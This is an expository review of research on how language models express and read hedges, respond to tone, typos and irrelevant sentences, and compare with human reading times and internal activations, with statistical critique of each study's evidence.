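Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, had GPT-5 mini write answers with varying degrees of confidence in seven languages. For 80 answers in each language, seven to ten native speakers gave lower and upper limits for how likely the AI seemed to think the answer was correct. The ranges were wide, averaging 23 points in English and 29 in Hindi, so a single number for each phrase would hide how vague the phrases are.

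Italian and Hindi speakers gave higher ratings than most others to the least confident answers, and Japanese speakers gave lower ratings to the most confident ones. These differences may come from the phrases as well as the readers, since GPT-5 mini wrote separate phrases for each language. The researchers also excluded people who gave low ratings to very confident answers or high ratings to very doubtful ones. This removes careless participants but could also remove people who read the phrases differently.

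Terranova and colleagues then compared four signals of confidence in 23 versions of open models, using 1,000 multiple-choice questions per language. The signals were the probability of the chosen option, agreement among ten sampled answers, a percentage the model stated, and a hedge. They converted each hedge into the confidence native speakers would perceive in it. A signal is well *calibrated* if, for example, answers with 70 percent confidence are right about 70 percent of the time.

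The models' internal probabilities were the best calibrated, followed by agreement among samples, hedges and, last, stated percentages. In some cases readers would perceive less than 25 percent confidence, even though a random guess among four options is right 25 percent of the time. The average calibration error of the internal probabilities was 0.11 when the model only had to pick an option and 0.28 when it also had to express its confidence in words.

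Multiple choice favours the internal probabilities, because the probability of the letter "B" is also the probability of that answer. When models wrote free answers, hedges did slightly better than internal probabilities, with an average error of 0.49 against 0.54, but both errors are very large. Calibration was best in English, which most of these studies use, so their results may be too optimistic for other languages.

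Readers also rely on more than the hedge. Petridis and colleagues describe earlier work by Steyvers and colleagues in which people overestimated the accuracy of models' answers. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no better.

### Hedges lost in summaries

A model that summarises a text has to interpret someone else's hedge and then choose its own words, so errors at both stages can combine. In June 2024, Belem and colleagues asked ChatGPT to write headlines for two passages with the same structure. One reported that scientists considered it "probable" that human activity causes climate change, and the other that they considered it "probable" that early vaccination increases the risk of autism. ChatGPT wrote that scientists "conclude" the first claim, but that a study "suggests" a "possible link" for the second.

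The first headline strengthened the hedge and the second weakened it, both in line with the facts. A responsible human editor might make the same changes, and Belem and colleagues didn't ask people to write headlines for comparison. But both headlines would mislead a reader who wants to know what the scientists reported. If the model's information is wrong or out of date, the same kind of change would distort accurate reports.

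Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts to see whether the summaries stated broader conclusions. For example, "the treatment was effective in this study" might become "the treatment is effective". DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B broadened conclusions in 26 to 73 percent of cases, even when the prompt asked for accuracy. In a direct comparison with human-written summaries, the models' summaries had nearly five times the odds of containing a broad generalisation.

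The second version of that sentence leaves out the limits on what the researchers found, though it drops no "probably" or "possibly". Leaving out limits can make a claim sound more certain just as much as dropping a hedge word can, but counting the hedge words that survive in a summary would not detect it.

### Can anything be done about it?

One way to make models hedge in line with their confidence is to estimate how confident a model is in each answer, add a phrase that people associate with that level, and train the model on the results. In Terranova and colleagues' comparison, instruction-tuned models were better calibrated in words and stated numbers than their base versions, so training can help. But Terranova and colleagues also note that reward models tend to score confident answers higher, which would worsen calibration. Liu and Cohan's results suggest that developers should test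 such training on subjects it didn't cover, because hedges that match a model's confidence on one set of questions may not do so on another.

Prompting alone seems less promising. Earlier work had found that telling models in a prompt that they were good at sensing their own uncertainty brought their hedges closer to human usage. When Liu and Cohan tried this prompt on four models, the confidence levels behind different hedges became harder to tell apart.

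VOCAL keeps the model's wording but changes how a program interprets it. After a standard statistical correction, the calibration error for GPT-4o's phrases fell from 0.13 to 0.03 across three sets of questions. This drop overstates the improvement, because a system that attached 80 percent to every answer would be perfectly calibrated if 80 percent of the answers were right, yet users couldn't tell from it which ones to check.

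A second approach is to have models state percentages. This avoids disagreement among readers about what "likely" means, but it doesn't improve the model's estimate of how often it's right. Stated percentages were the worst calibrated signal in Terranova and colleagues' study, and models tended to give multiples of five. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) also supports expressing confidence in words. A percentage is more useful if it comes from a better source, such as agreement among repeated answers, though that takes more computation.

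A third approach is to fix each word's meaning in advance, as several institutions do. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* compares some of their scales, which differ. "Likely" means 66 to 100 percent for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), 66 to 90 percent for the European Food Safety Authority, and 60 to 90 percent for NATO. When a model uses "likely" without naming a scale, the word could therefore mean any of these.

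Readers also tend to ignore official definitions. According to *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, people's interpretations of the IPCC's terms matched its scale poorly, and showing them the scale helped only slightly. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, tested four ways of presenting such a scale to 924 people. Understanding improved substantially only when the numbers were in brackets right after the phrase, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)".

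A fixed scale also requires the model to pick the right word for a given probability. Tang and colleagues tested this by giving GPT-4 a sample of 20 heights and asking whether the next one was, for instance, "likely" or "unlikely" to be below 99. In one sample, 12 of the 20 heights were below 99. GPT-4 did better than chance but was often inconsistent, and asking it to reason first clearly improved its results on only one of four measures. The strongest models in Petridis and colleagues' test converted between words and numbers much more reliably. For those models, arriving at the right number is probably the harder problem.

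## Does wording that people treat as filler change a model's answer?

A colleague reading an engineer's update would draw the same conclusions about the tests and the logs with or without "Hi! Just a quick update". To test whether a model would do the same, researchers keep a task fixed, add a courtesy, an insult or an irrelevant sentence, and compare the answers. For example, in *Does Tone Change the Answer?*, Cai, Shen and colleagues (2025) gave models three versions of each multiple-choice question. The neutral version was the question alone, the very polite one began "Would you be so kind as to solve the following question?", and the very rude one began "You poor creature, do you even know how to solve this?"

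### Small effects and chance

Tone usually changes accuracy by a few percentage points at most, and chance alone can produce a difference that large. A model's answers vary from run to run, even at settings meant to make them repeatable. In *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Dobariya, 2026), GPT-4o answered the same 570 neutrally worded questions ten times, and its accuracy ranged from 86.8 to 89.1 percent. Anyone who tested each tone only once could mistake a difference of this size for an effect of tone.

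Repeated runs average out this variation, but the result still depends on which questions happen to be in the test. In a 2025 pilot with 50 questions, Dobariya and Kumar found that GPT-4o scored 84.8 percent with very rude prompts and 80.8 percent with very polite ones, a gap of only two questions. When they ran a 50-question test again for *Mind Your Tone* (2026), the scores were 82.6 and 82.2 percent.

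Studies that compare many tones, subjects and models will find some statistically significant differences by chance. Cai and colleagues tested GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout on 1,446 questions from six subjects, with ten runs per question in each tone. In 36 comparisons with the other two tones, very rude prompts did worse in 27, better in five and equally well in four.

Only three of the 36 differences were significant, all between neutral and very rude prompts. GPT-4o mini and Llama lost about three points in philosophy, and Llama lost two in law. Gemini showed no significant effect. At the usual 5 percent threshold, 36 comparisons would produce about two significant results even if tone made no difference. None of the three would pass a Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of comparisons.

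The 27 to 5 split is also weaker evidence than it looks, because each very rude score appears in two comparisons. Pooling questions gives better evidence. Across the three humanities subjects, Llama scored 1.9 points higher with neutral prompts than with very rude ones (95 percent confidence interval 0.7 to 3.1).

### Flattery and threats

Dobariya and Kumar's main test asked 570 questions from 57 subjects in seven tones, including flattery ("You are the smartest and most knowledgeable one I have known") and threats ("If you don't get this question right, I will destroy you"). The models had to answer with a single letter. A few months later, Kumar and Dobariya reused the questions with new wording for each tone and told the models to reason step by step. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

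| | Letter only: neutral | Flattery | Threat | Step by step: neutral | Flattery | Threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.3 | 80.8 | 79.3 | 87.8 | 88.6 | 88.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 82.4 | 78.1 | 71.2 | 86.4 | 86.3 | 86.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.4 | 89.8 | 90.7 | 90.1 | 89.2 | 88.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 70.9 | 60.5 | 64.2 | 88.2 | 86.8 | 87.0 |

In the first test, threats slightly raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's score and lowered GPT-5-nano's by 11 points. Dobariya and Kumar corrected for multiple comparisons, but for most models they treated the ten runs as their data points, so their statistical tests show only that the differences would probably recur on the same questions. Under threat, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered seven or eight more of the 570 questions correctly, a gain that might not appear with a different set of questions. GPT-5-nano answered over 60 fewer correctly, which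 is much harder to attribute to chance.

Dobariya and Kumar suggest that a threat might make Gemini 2.5 Flash reason for longer, while GPT-5-nano might treat it as a possible violation of the rules. They call this speculative, since they couldn't see inside the models.

In the second test, the large losses disappeared. Writing out the steps probably helped Flash Lite, whose accuracy on neutral prompts rose by 17 points. But the prompt wording and some settings had also changed, so we can't tell how much of the difference was due to the reasoning.

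The tone that worked best changed between the two tests for all four models. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, did best with threats in the first test and with neutral prompts in the second. Advice to be rude or polite to a particular model therefore has little support. A neutral prompt was a safe choice because it never scored more than about two points below the best tone for any model in either test. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and most are cheaper versions, so these results may not hold for the strongest models of late 2026.

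### Longer answers and better answers

Tone had a larger effect on the length of answers. In Kumar and Dobariya's step-by-step test, GPT-4o's answers averaged 223 tokens after rude prompts and 291 after flattery. Flash Lite's averaged 1,222 after neutral prompts and 2,195 after polite ones.

But the added sentences also contained instructions. The rude one told the model not to "give any extra text", the neutral one asked for a "single letter", and the polite one asked it to read the question carefully. A model that wrote more after the polite prompt may have been responding to these instructions rather than the tone.

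Alavi, Nozari and Luangrath (2025), in *Cost Transparency of Enterprise AI Adoption*, came closer to changing politeness alone. They took real requests to ChatGPT, such as "Can you please find me a stevia-free chocolate protein powder?", and had GPT-4 Turbo rewrite each in the opposite tone. Across 15,961 pairs, after allowing for the length of the request, GPT-4 Turbo's answers to the polite versions were about 14 tokens shorter, which is only 3 percent of a typical answer. The 401 people who rated a sample of the answers saw no significant difference in quality, giving averages of 5.26 out of 7 for polite requests and 5.37 for the others.

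The effect of tone may also depend on the language. In *No Universal Courtesy*, Mehta, Saxena and colleagues (2026) gave five models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-Chat, requests in English, Hindi and Spanish. The requests ranged from deferential ("I am sorry to bother you, but could you explain how quantum entanglement works?") to insulting. In Spanish, blunt, challenging requests scored 0.068 higher than friendly ones on a quality scale from 0 to 1. The type of request had no significant effect in English or Hindi, although the researchers recommend deferential Hindi prompts in their abstract.

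In English, the tone of the earlier conversation mattered more, with answers scoring 0.030 higher after a polite history than after a rude one. However, software calculated all these scores by averaging eight measures, such as readability, grammar and the similarity of neighbouring sentences, so an answer could score well and still be wrong. People also might not notice a difference of 0.03.

### Typos and exclamation marks in patients' messages

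Small changes matter more when the answer is medical advice. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) altered about 200 medical queries. Some were posts from a Reddit forum, and others were patients' questions attached to cancer summaries that GPT-4 had written. GPT-4, two Llama 3 models and a medical model called Palmyra-Med then replied to both versions of each query.

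A model can give different advice when it gets the same message twice, so the researchers also reran the original messages and subtracted the changes this produced. The table shows, in percentage points, the remaining changes in whether the models told patients to manage their condition at home. The last column covers cases where the patient needed more care, according to clinicians' answers.

| Change to the message | Advice changed | Changed to less care | Wrongly changed to less care |
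|---|---|---|---|
| Colourful language | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |
| Uncertain language | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Typos | 7.0 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Exclamation marks | 6.8 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.6 | 3.1 |

All of these effects except the 1.0 for typos were significant after correction. Overall accuracy did not change, so a test that reported only accuracy would not have shown these effects. In a separate test, typos, extra spaces and changes of capitalisation lowered the models' diagnostic accuracy on exam-style cases by about 6 to 9 points.

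MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* describes the main result as a 7 to 9 percent increase in suggestions that patients manage at home, but that figure counts changes in both directions. The average shift towards managing at home was about 4.6 points, which is still a serious problem if patients rely on the advice.

Some of the changes may come from the method. Llama 3 8B, a small model, rewrote the messages in uncertain and colourful language and classified the advice in the models' replies. The researchers checked samples of its work by hand, but any errors that depended on the style of the reply would affect the results.

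### Irrelevant sentences in maths problems

Unlike a courtesy, an irrelevant sentence has content, but that content doesn't bear on the question. The effect is easy to measure in maths problems because adding one doesn't change the correct answer. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) uses problems in which the reader has a cat and a dog, and an added sentence gives the probability that the animals have certain weights. When Qwen3-4B-Thinking got such problems wrong, it had given more attention to the added text, meaning that its calculations drew more heavily on those tokens. This could be because the sentence distracted the model, or because a model that is already confused goes back to irrelevant text more often.

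Adding two irrelevant details to the school problems in *BanglaMATH* (2025), which are written in Bangla, lowered the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 by about 20 percent. The effect can also depend on model size. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026), researchers added irrelevant numbers to worked examples in the prompts of Llama 2 models, and on the harder problems only the smallest model clearly got worse. But Llama 2 dates from 2023, and Gemini and DeepSeek lost accuracy on *BanglaMATH* despite being much stronger models.

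The content of an irrelevant sentence also affects how easy it is to ignore. In a problem about apples, a remark about how many apples a neighbour has is harder to ignore than one about the weather, so *DAGGER* (2026) builds its irrelevant sentences around people and objects already in the problem.

Such sentences could mislead people too. Readers expect what a writer includes to be relevant (Grice's maxim of Relation), and pupils learn that most numbers in a school problem are there to be used. To show that a model reads these problems differently from people, researchers would have to give people the same versions and compare how much each group's accuracy drops.

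*The Illusion of Robustness* added irrelevant context and found that average accuracy can also hide changes in individual answers. A user who asks one question cares more about that answer than about average accuracy.

### Is the wording empty for people?

Dobariya and Kumar write that a human expert can consciously ignore a threat and focus on the question, but they didn't test any people. Tone does affect people in other settings. Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues cite research linking the emotion and uncertainty in patients' language to differences in the care they receive.

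*The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest comparison of models and people on this question. Thirty-six medical students and four models read 800 versions of medical cases. Three students read each version, and no student saw two versions of the same case. The researchers conclude that changes in style affected models more than people.

Their evidence is weaker than it looks because their measure of stability also depends on how varied the answers are. They used *mutual information*, which measures how much knowing the answer to the original case helps predict the answer to the altered one. A model that recommends tests in 98 percent of cases and never changes its answer would score only 0.14 bits, because its answers hardly vary. A student who recommends tests in 60 percent of cases and changes one answer in ten, equally often in each direction,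 would score about 0.5 bits and so appear more stable than the model, despite changing more answers.

This is a concern here because the models recommended tests or other resources for almost every patient and almost never advised managing at home, while the students' answers varied much more. So the comparison can't show that style affected the models more than the students.

The students' advice changed a lot when GPT-4 turned the cases into conversations or summaries. They recommended managing at home over 30 percent more often after reading summaries than after reading the original cases, while the models' advice changed little. But a summary may leave out symptoms, so the students could have been responding to missing information. The models may have changed little because they gave nearly the same advice to everyone.

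Some of the supposed filler also changes a message's meaning for a human reader. The researchers told Llama 3 8B to add words such as "maybe", "possibly" and "sort of" to make patients sound uncertain. A doctor who reads "I think I maybe have chest pain" learns that the patient isn't sure. Colourful versions added "really" and "very", which can make a symptom sound worse.

Researchers could ask people whether the original and reworded requests mean the same thing, but those who studied tone and medical wording relied mostly on their own judgement or on software. Alavi and colleagues, for instance, reported an average computed similarity of 0.93 between the two versions, where 1 means identical, but a high score doesn't guarantee that people would draw the same conclusions from both.

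A changed answer is a mistake if the wording gave the model no reason to change it. A threat has no bearing on the answer to an anatomy question, so GPT-5-nano's loss of 11 points can only be distraction. A patient's "maybe" is evidence about the symptom, and a model that ignored it would be reading less carefully than a person. Typos are harder to classify because they may show that the writer was in a hurry or isn't fluent in English, which is a good reason to reply in simpler words but not to recommend less medical care.

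If a model treats a feature of the text as information, that feature should shift its advice mostly one way. Typos often changed the advice but didn't significantly shift it towards less care, which looks more like instability. Colourful language did shift it towards less care, perhaps because the models took patients who sounded dramatic less seriously. A more direct test would be to replace the hedges or exclamations with a plain statement of what they might convey, such as that the patient is unsure about the pain. If the plain statement changed the advice in the same way as the original wording, the model was probably using that wording as evidence about the patient.

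## Do models and people process the words of a text alike?

The evidence so far comes from what people and models do after they have finished reading. Researchers can also compare them at each word, by timing how long a person spends on it and calculating how unexpected it was for the model. This requires access to a model's probabilities and often its inner workings, so nearly all these studies use small open models such as GPT-2, from 2019. Their results may not hold for the strongest models of late 2026.

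### Surprisal and reading time

The usual measure of how unexpected a word is in its context is its *surprisal*:

$$s(w_t) = -\log_2 p(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1}).$$

Surprisal is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2, and each halving of a word's probability adds one bit. A word with a probability of 1/4 has a surprisal of 2 bits, and a word with a probability of 1/1024 has a surprisal of 10 bits.

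*Surprisal theory*, which John Hale proposed in 2001 and Roger Levy developed in 2008, holds that the effort of processing a word rises in proportion to its surprisal. The theory is about the reader's own expectations, which nobody can observe directly. Researchers can ask people to guess the next word, but Yoshida, Isono and colleagues (2026), in *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects*, point out that this can't measure low probabilities reliably. Small differences between low probabilities matter because surprisal is logarithmic. A drop from 0.0099 to 0.0001 adds as much surprisal as a drop from 0.99 to 0.01, about 6.6 bits. Researchers therefore usually take the probabilities from a language model.

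Reading times come mainly from two methods. An eye tracker can record *gaze duration*, the time between a reader's eyes first landing on a word and leaving it. In *self-paced reading*, the reader presses a key to reveal each new word, and the computer records the time between presses. Researchers then fit a regression, which in a simple form is

$$\mathrm{RT}_t = \beta_0 + \beta_1 s(w_t) + \beta_2 s(w_{t-1}) + \beta_3\,\mathrm{length}_t + \beta_4\,\mathrm{frequency}_t + \varepsilon_t.$$

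Here $\beta_1$ is the extra reading time per bit of surprisal. The equation includes the previous word's surprisal because a difficult word often slows the reader at the next word too.

Long and rare words take longer to read regardless of their surprisal, so researchers also fit the regression without surprisal and measure how much worse it predicts reading times. *Reverse-Engineering the Reader* (Kiegeland, Wilcox and colleagues, 2024) defines this difference as the average gain in log-likelihood per word from adding surprisal. A larger gain means the model's surprisals better predict where people slow down.

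But readers can spend the same time on a word and interpret it differently. Two colleagues could each spend a quarter of a second on "some" in the engineer's message, and one could conclude that some tests failed while the other left the question open.

### Why better models began to fit worse

Early studies found that models that were better at predicting text were also better at predicting reading times. Michaelov and Levy (2026), in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, describe later studies which found that past a certain size, larger models fit reading times worse, and so did models with more training. In the Pythia family, the fit peaked after about 2 billion of the 300 billion training tokens and then declined.

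Kiegeland and colleagues found the same trade-off when they trained GPT-2 models further so that their surprisals would predict reading times better. The models became worse at predicting the next word.

The reversal doesn't occur with every text. For *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained five Chinese models on the same 30 billion tokens and compared them with the eye movements of people reading three kinds of text. The table shows how much surprisal improved predictions of the total time readers spent on each word. The figures depend on the number of observations, so they can be compared only within a row.

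| Parameters | 14 million | 70 million | 160 million | 410 million | 1.4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detective novel | 1216 | 2219 | 2506 | 2610 | 2642 |
| News reports | 365 | 488 | 508 | 396 | 396 |
| Encyclopedia-style passages | 100 | 103 | 100 | 68 | 28 |

The largest model fit best on the novel and worst on the encyclopedia-style passages. Genre might explain this, but one novel isn't enough to tell.

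One proposed explanation for the reversal is that large models predict rare words too well. Because they are trained on far more text than any person reads, they can give an obscure name a fairly high probability. People still slow down at the name, so the regression underestimates their reading time. Michaelov and Levy cite studies that found this pattern, especially for rare nouns and adjectives.

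Another explanation is that people quickly forget the exact words of a sentence, while a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, can use every word in its context. *Human-like Fleeting Memory Improves Language Learning but Impairs Reading Time Prediction* (Thamma and Heilbron, 2025) tested this by training small models whose access to earlier words faded after the most recent ten tokens. These models predicted text slightly better than otherwise identical ones and scored 1 to 2 percentage points higher on a grammar test, but they predicted reading times worse, in both self-paced reading and eye tracking.

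Two earlier studies found that making models favour recent words improved the fit to reading times, but in one of them the researchers tuned the strength of this preference to those same reading times. Thamma and Heilbron's result also doesn't fit the explanation based on rare words. Their models were trained on only 10 or 100 million words, roughly what a child hears, and didn't systematically underestimate how long people spend on rare words. There may be several reasons why a better predictor of text can be a worse predictor of reading times.

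Michaelov and Levy propose that reading times mostly follow simple statistics, such as how common a word is and how often it follows the word or two before it. Their argument starts from the fact that readers typically look at a word for less than 250 milliseconds, while an eye movement takes over 100 milliseconds to prepare. The eyes therefore often start to move on before the brain has had time to fully interpret the preceding words.

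Researchers calculated surprisal from counts of word sequences in very large collections of text. Surprisal based on a word alone, or on the word and the one before it, generally correlated best with reading times, and the correlation weakened as the sequences got longer. The researchers also compared versions of neural models saved at different points in training. The more closely a version's surprisals matched these simple statistics, the better they matched reading times. For the Pythia models, a version's match to two-word statistics and its match to the time readers first spent on a word had a correlation of at least 0.97.

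That correlation is less decisive than it looks, because many other things about a model also change during training. Zhu and colleagues found that a model can move away from simple statistics without losing much of its fit to reading time. Their largest model's resemblance to three-word statistics fell by the same amount on the novel and the news reports, but its fit to total reading time fell from its peak by only 3 percent on the novel, compared with 24 percent on the news.

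### Earlier layers fit better than the output

All of these studies used a model's final output probabilities, which a transformer computes through a stack of layers. In *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally*, Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2025) calculated surprisals from each layer of 21 models. They applied the output step directly to the numbers that represent the text at each layer, skipping the layers after it.

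Earlier layers of the models usually fit gaze durations and self-paced reading times better than the output did. For one set of self-paced data, the gain in log-likelihood, multiplied by 1,000, averaged 23.6 for the first fifth of the layers and 7.1 for the last fifth. But when people read the same stories in a *Maze* task, where they choose each next word from two candidates, the gain was 1.6 for the first fifth and 31.8 for the last. Later layers also tended to better fit the N400, a brain response that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word appears.

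Kuribayashi and colleagues suggest that fast measures reflect an early stage of human processing and slower ones a later stage. Surprisals from the early layers were also closer to two-word statistics, which agrees with Michaelov and Levy's account.

When the researchers compared each model's best layer instead of its output, larger models generally fit human data as well as smaller ones or better. Larger models tend to have more layers to choose from, which gives them an advantage in this comparison, but the result doesn't depend on only a few layers. In five data sets with a clear change of this kind, typically about 80 percent of a large model's layers beat the best output score in its family. Larger models still fit worse than smaller ones in one set of Maze data and in several languages other than English.

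### A sentence that leads readers astray

Models and people differ much more on sentences that invite a wrong interpretation. Timkey, Dillon and Linzen (2026), in *Why are language models less surprised than humans?*, give this example:

> The girl fed the lamb was upset because she asked for beef.

When a sentence begins "The girl fed the lamb", most readers first assume that the girl is feeding the lamb, and then find that the later word "was" doesn't fit. The correct interpretation is that somebody fed lamb to the girl. Linguists call this a *garden-path* sentence. Writing "The girl who was fed the lamb" removes the ambiguity, so researchers can compare reading times for the same words in both versions.

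In a large 2024 experiment by Huang and colleagues, people took over 300 milliseconds longer to read "was" and the next two words in the ambiguous versions of such sentences. GPT-2's surprisal for those words was about 4 bits higher. In ordinary sentences, each extra bit added roughly 2 milliseconds, so the surprisal predicted a slowdown of only about 8 milliseconds. At that rate, a 300-millisecond slowdown would require 150 extra bits, which would make the words about $10^{45}$ times less probable.

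Either people do something that surprisal doesn't capture, such as going back to reanalyse the sentence, or their expectations differ from the model's. For example, people may keep fewer interpretations in mind at once than the model does. Timkey and colleagues tested this possibility using models that predict words from explicit sentence structures, varying the maximum number of structures a model could consider from 1 to 1,000.

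Tighter limits mostly increased the predicted slowdown, but it was still far too small, even when the researchers removed every structure in which the girl was being fed. The remaining structures all make "was" ungrammatical, yet the models still gave the word much too high a probability to account for the human slowdown. Models that kept more structures also fit ordinary sentences better, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed human limit of a few structures.

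Yoshida and colleagues asked whether any neural model could match people. They trained GPT-2 further on reading times for three types of garden-path sentence, and tested it on sentences with different verbs and different words at the point where readers slow down. Before this training, the smallest GPT-2 predicted 7 to 19 percent of the human slowdown at the word after the one that reveals the misreading, depending on the type of sentence. Afterwards it predicted 73 to 83 percent.

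The trained models also fit reading times for ordinary text better. They became worse at predicting words, but not drastically. On one collection of stories, the small model's *perplexity* rose from 53 to 80, meaning it was as uncertain as if choosing among 80 equally likely words instead of 53. Training on one type of garden-path sentence improved predictions for the other two, so the model had learned more than how to handle a single construction.

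This shows that surprisal from a neural model can account for most of the slowdown, so the failure of ordinary models doesn't refute surprisal theory. But the researchers fitted the model's probabilities to the reading times, so the result doesn't show that people's expectations resemble the model's. They also didn't test whether the model understood who had been fed.

Yoshida and colleagues also point out that if researchers can train a model to reproduce any pattern of reading times, no pattern could count against surprisal theory. To look for a pattern that training could not reproduce, they used a slowdown that most researchers attribute to memory. People read "attacked" more slowly in "the reporter that the senator attacked" than in "the reporter that attacked the senator". Training on such pairs reproduced at most 22 percent of the slowdown and usually worsened the fit to ordinary text.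 However, the regression in this test left out the surprisal of the preceding words, so the predicted reading times were based on less information.

### What models store at punctuation and small words

Human readers pay little attention to commas and words like "the". Models may rely on them more. Researchers can study this by examining a model's *activations*, the numbers it computes for each token at each layer.

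In *probing*, researchers train a second system to recover a piece of information from the activations. If it succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the model may not use it. In an *intervention*, researchers change the activations and check whether the output changes. This can show that the activations affect the output, although a drastic change may disrupt the model for unrelated reasons.

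In *LLM-Microscope*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) tested which tokens hold the most information about the text before them. They trained a copy of each model to reconstruct that text from a single token's activations. Reconstruction worked best from punctuation, prepositions and words such as "the", and worst from nouns and adjectives.

They then deleted such tokens from test questions. Llama 3 8B's accuracy on exam questions fell from 43.0 to 41.9 percent without punctuation and to 36.5 percent without common function words. When GPT-4o deleted only tokens it classified as safe to remove, accuracy fell to 40.3 percent. On a test with longer texts, this kind of deletion lowered Mistral 7B's accuracy from 37.3 to 31.2 percent.

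These losses don't prove that the models were using context stored at the deleted tokens, because words like "in" and "and" also carry meaning, and text without them is unlike most of a model's training data. The study also didn't test people on the shortened questions, so it can't show that people depend on these words any less.

In *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) tested how much models rely on punctuation by changing their activations. They trained three models to answer puzzles such as "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?" Then, one layer at a time, they set the activations at full stops and question marks to zero, or set all the others to zero instead. They counted punctuation as necessary if the model failed after the first change, and sufficient if it still answered correctly after the second. Punctuation was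 both necessary and sufficient in five of GPT-2's 12 layers, one of a DeepSeek model's 24, and none of Gemma's.

Razzhigaev and colleagues' finding that punctuation holds a lot of context therefore doesn't mean that every model depends on punctuation. Even GPT-2's result may partly reflect the position of the question mark, which comes at the end of the puzzle, because models of this kind normally compute their answer from the last token.

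Chauhan and colleagues avoided this problem in another test by replacing the activations at the first full stop with those from a different puzzle, then asking the model about that other puzzle. When they did this at one layer, the DeepSeek model gave the answer that fitted the other puzzle about 60 percent of the time, compared with about 20 percent for most other layers. In DeepSeek, the full stop evidently carried information about the sentence before it, but Gemma's answers hardly changed.

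### A direction for expressing doubt

Interventions can also reveal what makes a model hedge. Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, collected questions that a model answered with a lot of doubt and questions that it answered with very little. At each layer, they averaged the activations $h(x)$ at the last token of each question $x$ and took the difference:

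$$r = \operatorname{mean}_{x \in \text{doubtful}} h(x) - \operatorname{mean}_{x \in \text{confident}} h(x).$$

The researchers scaled the resulting direction in activation space to length 1 and added multiples of it to the activations while the model was answering. Adding the direction made Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B express more doubt, and subtracting it made them express less. A direction found with one set of trivia questions also worked on two other sets.

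A language model scored how much doubt the answers expressed, both to choose the questions and to judge the results, so its errors could have affected both steps. To address this, the researchers confirmed the result with a direction they had found in another way. The experiment shows that changing the activations along one direction is enough to change how a model hedges, but other directions might have the same effect. It also tested only the model's own answers, so the same direction may not affect how sure the model thinks an engineer is when she writes "probably".

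Ji and colleagues compared how much doubt a model's wording expressed with how much the meaning of its answers varied when it answered the same question repeatedly. For Llama 3.1 8B, the correlations on three sets of questions were 0.59, 0.38 and 0.05. Some of this mismatch comes from the measure, because a model that replies "I don't know" every time expresses a lot of doubt but its answers don't vary.

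When a model's answers varied more than its wording suggested, the researchers shifted its activations towards doubt. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share of confident wrong answers fell from 32 to 22 percent on average. But the share of refusals rose from 19 to 28 percent, and the model gave slightly fewer correct answers.

Pushing the activations in a random direction also reduced the share of confident wrong answers. On one set of questions, it lowered the share from 23.3 to 20.1 percent, almost as much as the doubt direction, which lowered it to 19.0 percent. On another set, the doubt direction worked much better, lowering the share from 40.2 to 26.2 percent, while a random direction lowered it to 35.2 percent.

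## Do models carry out instructions as their writers meant them?

Researchers can also use the numbers inside a model to study how it responds to an instruction. A user who asks for an "enthusiastic" article expects it to be livelier, but not less truthful. Jones and colleagues developed a method called TED (*thesaurus error detector*) to find phrases that change a model's output in ways people don't expect. Two phrases have similar *operational semantics* in a model if adding either to the prompt changes the output in much the same way.

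### How TED works

TED builds one thesaurus from the model and another from people's judgements, then looks for pairs of phrases on which the two disagree.

To build the model's thesaurus, the researchers had it answer 100 ethical questions, such as why it's okay for a company to test its products on animals. They then told it to edit each answer to fit a phrase $w$, for example to be more "enthusiastic". Call the edited answer $o_{w,i}$, and let $x_i$ be a plain prompt that asks for an edit without naming any quality. TED calculates how the numbers representing the plain prompt would have to change to make the model more likely to produce the enthusiastic answer:

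$$e_{\mathrm{op}}(w) = \frac{1}{100}\sum_{i=1}^{100} \nabla_{e(x_i)} \log p(o_{w,i} \mid x_i).$$

Here $e(x_i)$ is the list of numbers for one token of the plain prompt. The *gradient*, $\nabla$, gives how fast the log-probability of the edited answer rises as each of those numbers increases. Averaging over 100 questions leaves mostly the phrase's general effect, rather than its effect on one answer about animal testing.

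Each phrase now has a list of numbers that points in some direction. TED compares two phrases by *cosine similarity*:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert\,\lVert b \rVert}.$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), it is 0.96. For Mistral 7B, the researchers counted phrases as similar at 0.93 or above and as dissimilar below −0.1. For Llama 3 8B, the thresholds were 0.98 and −0.5.

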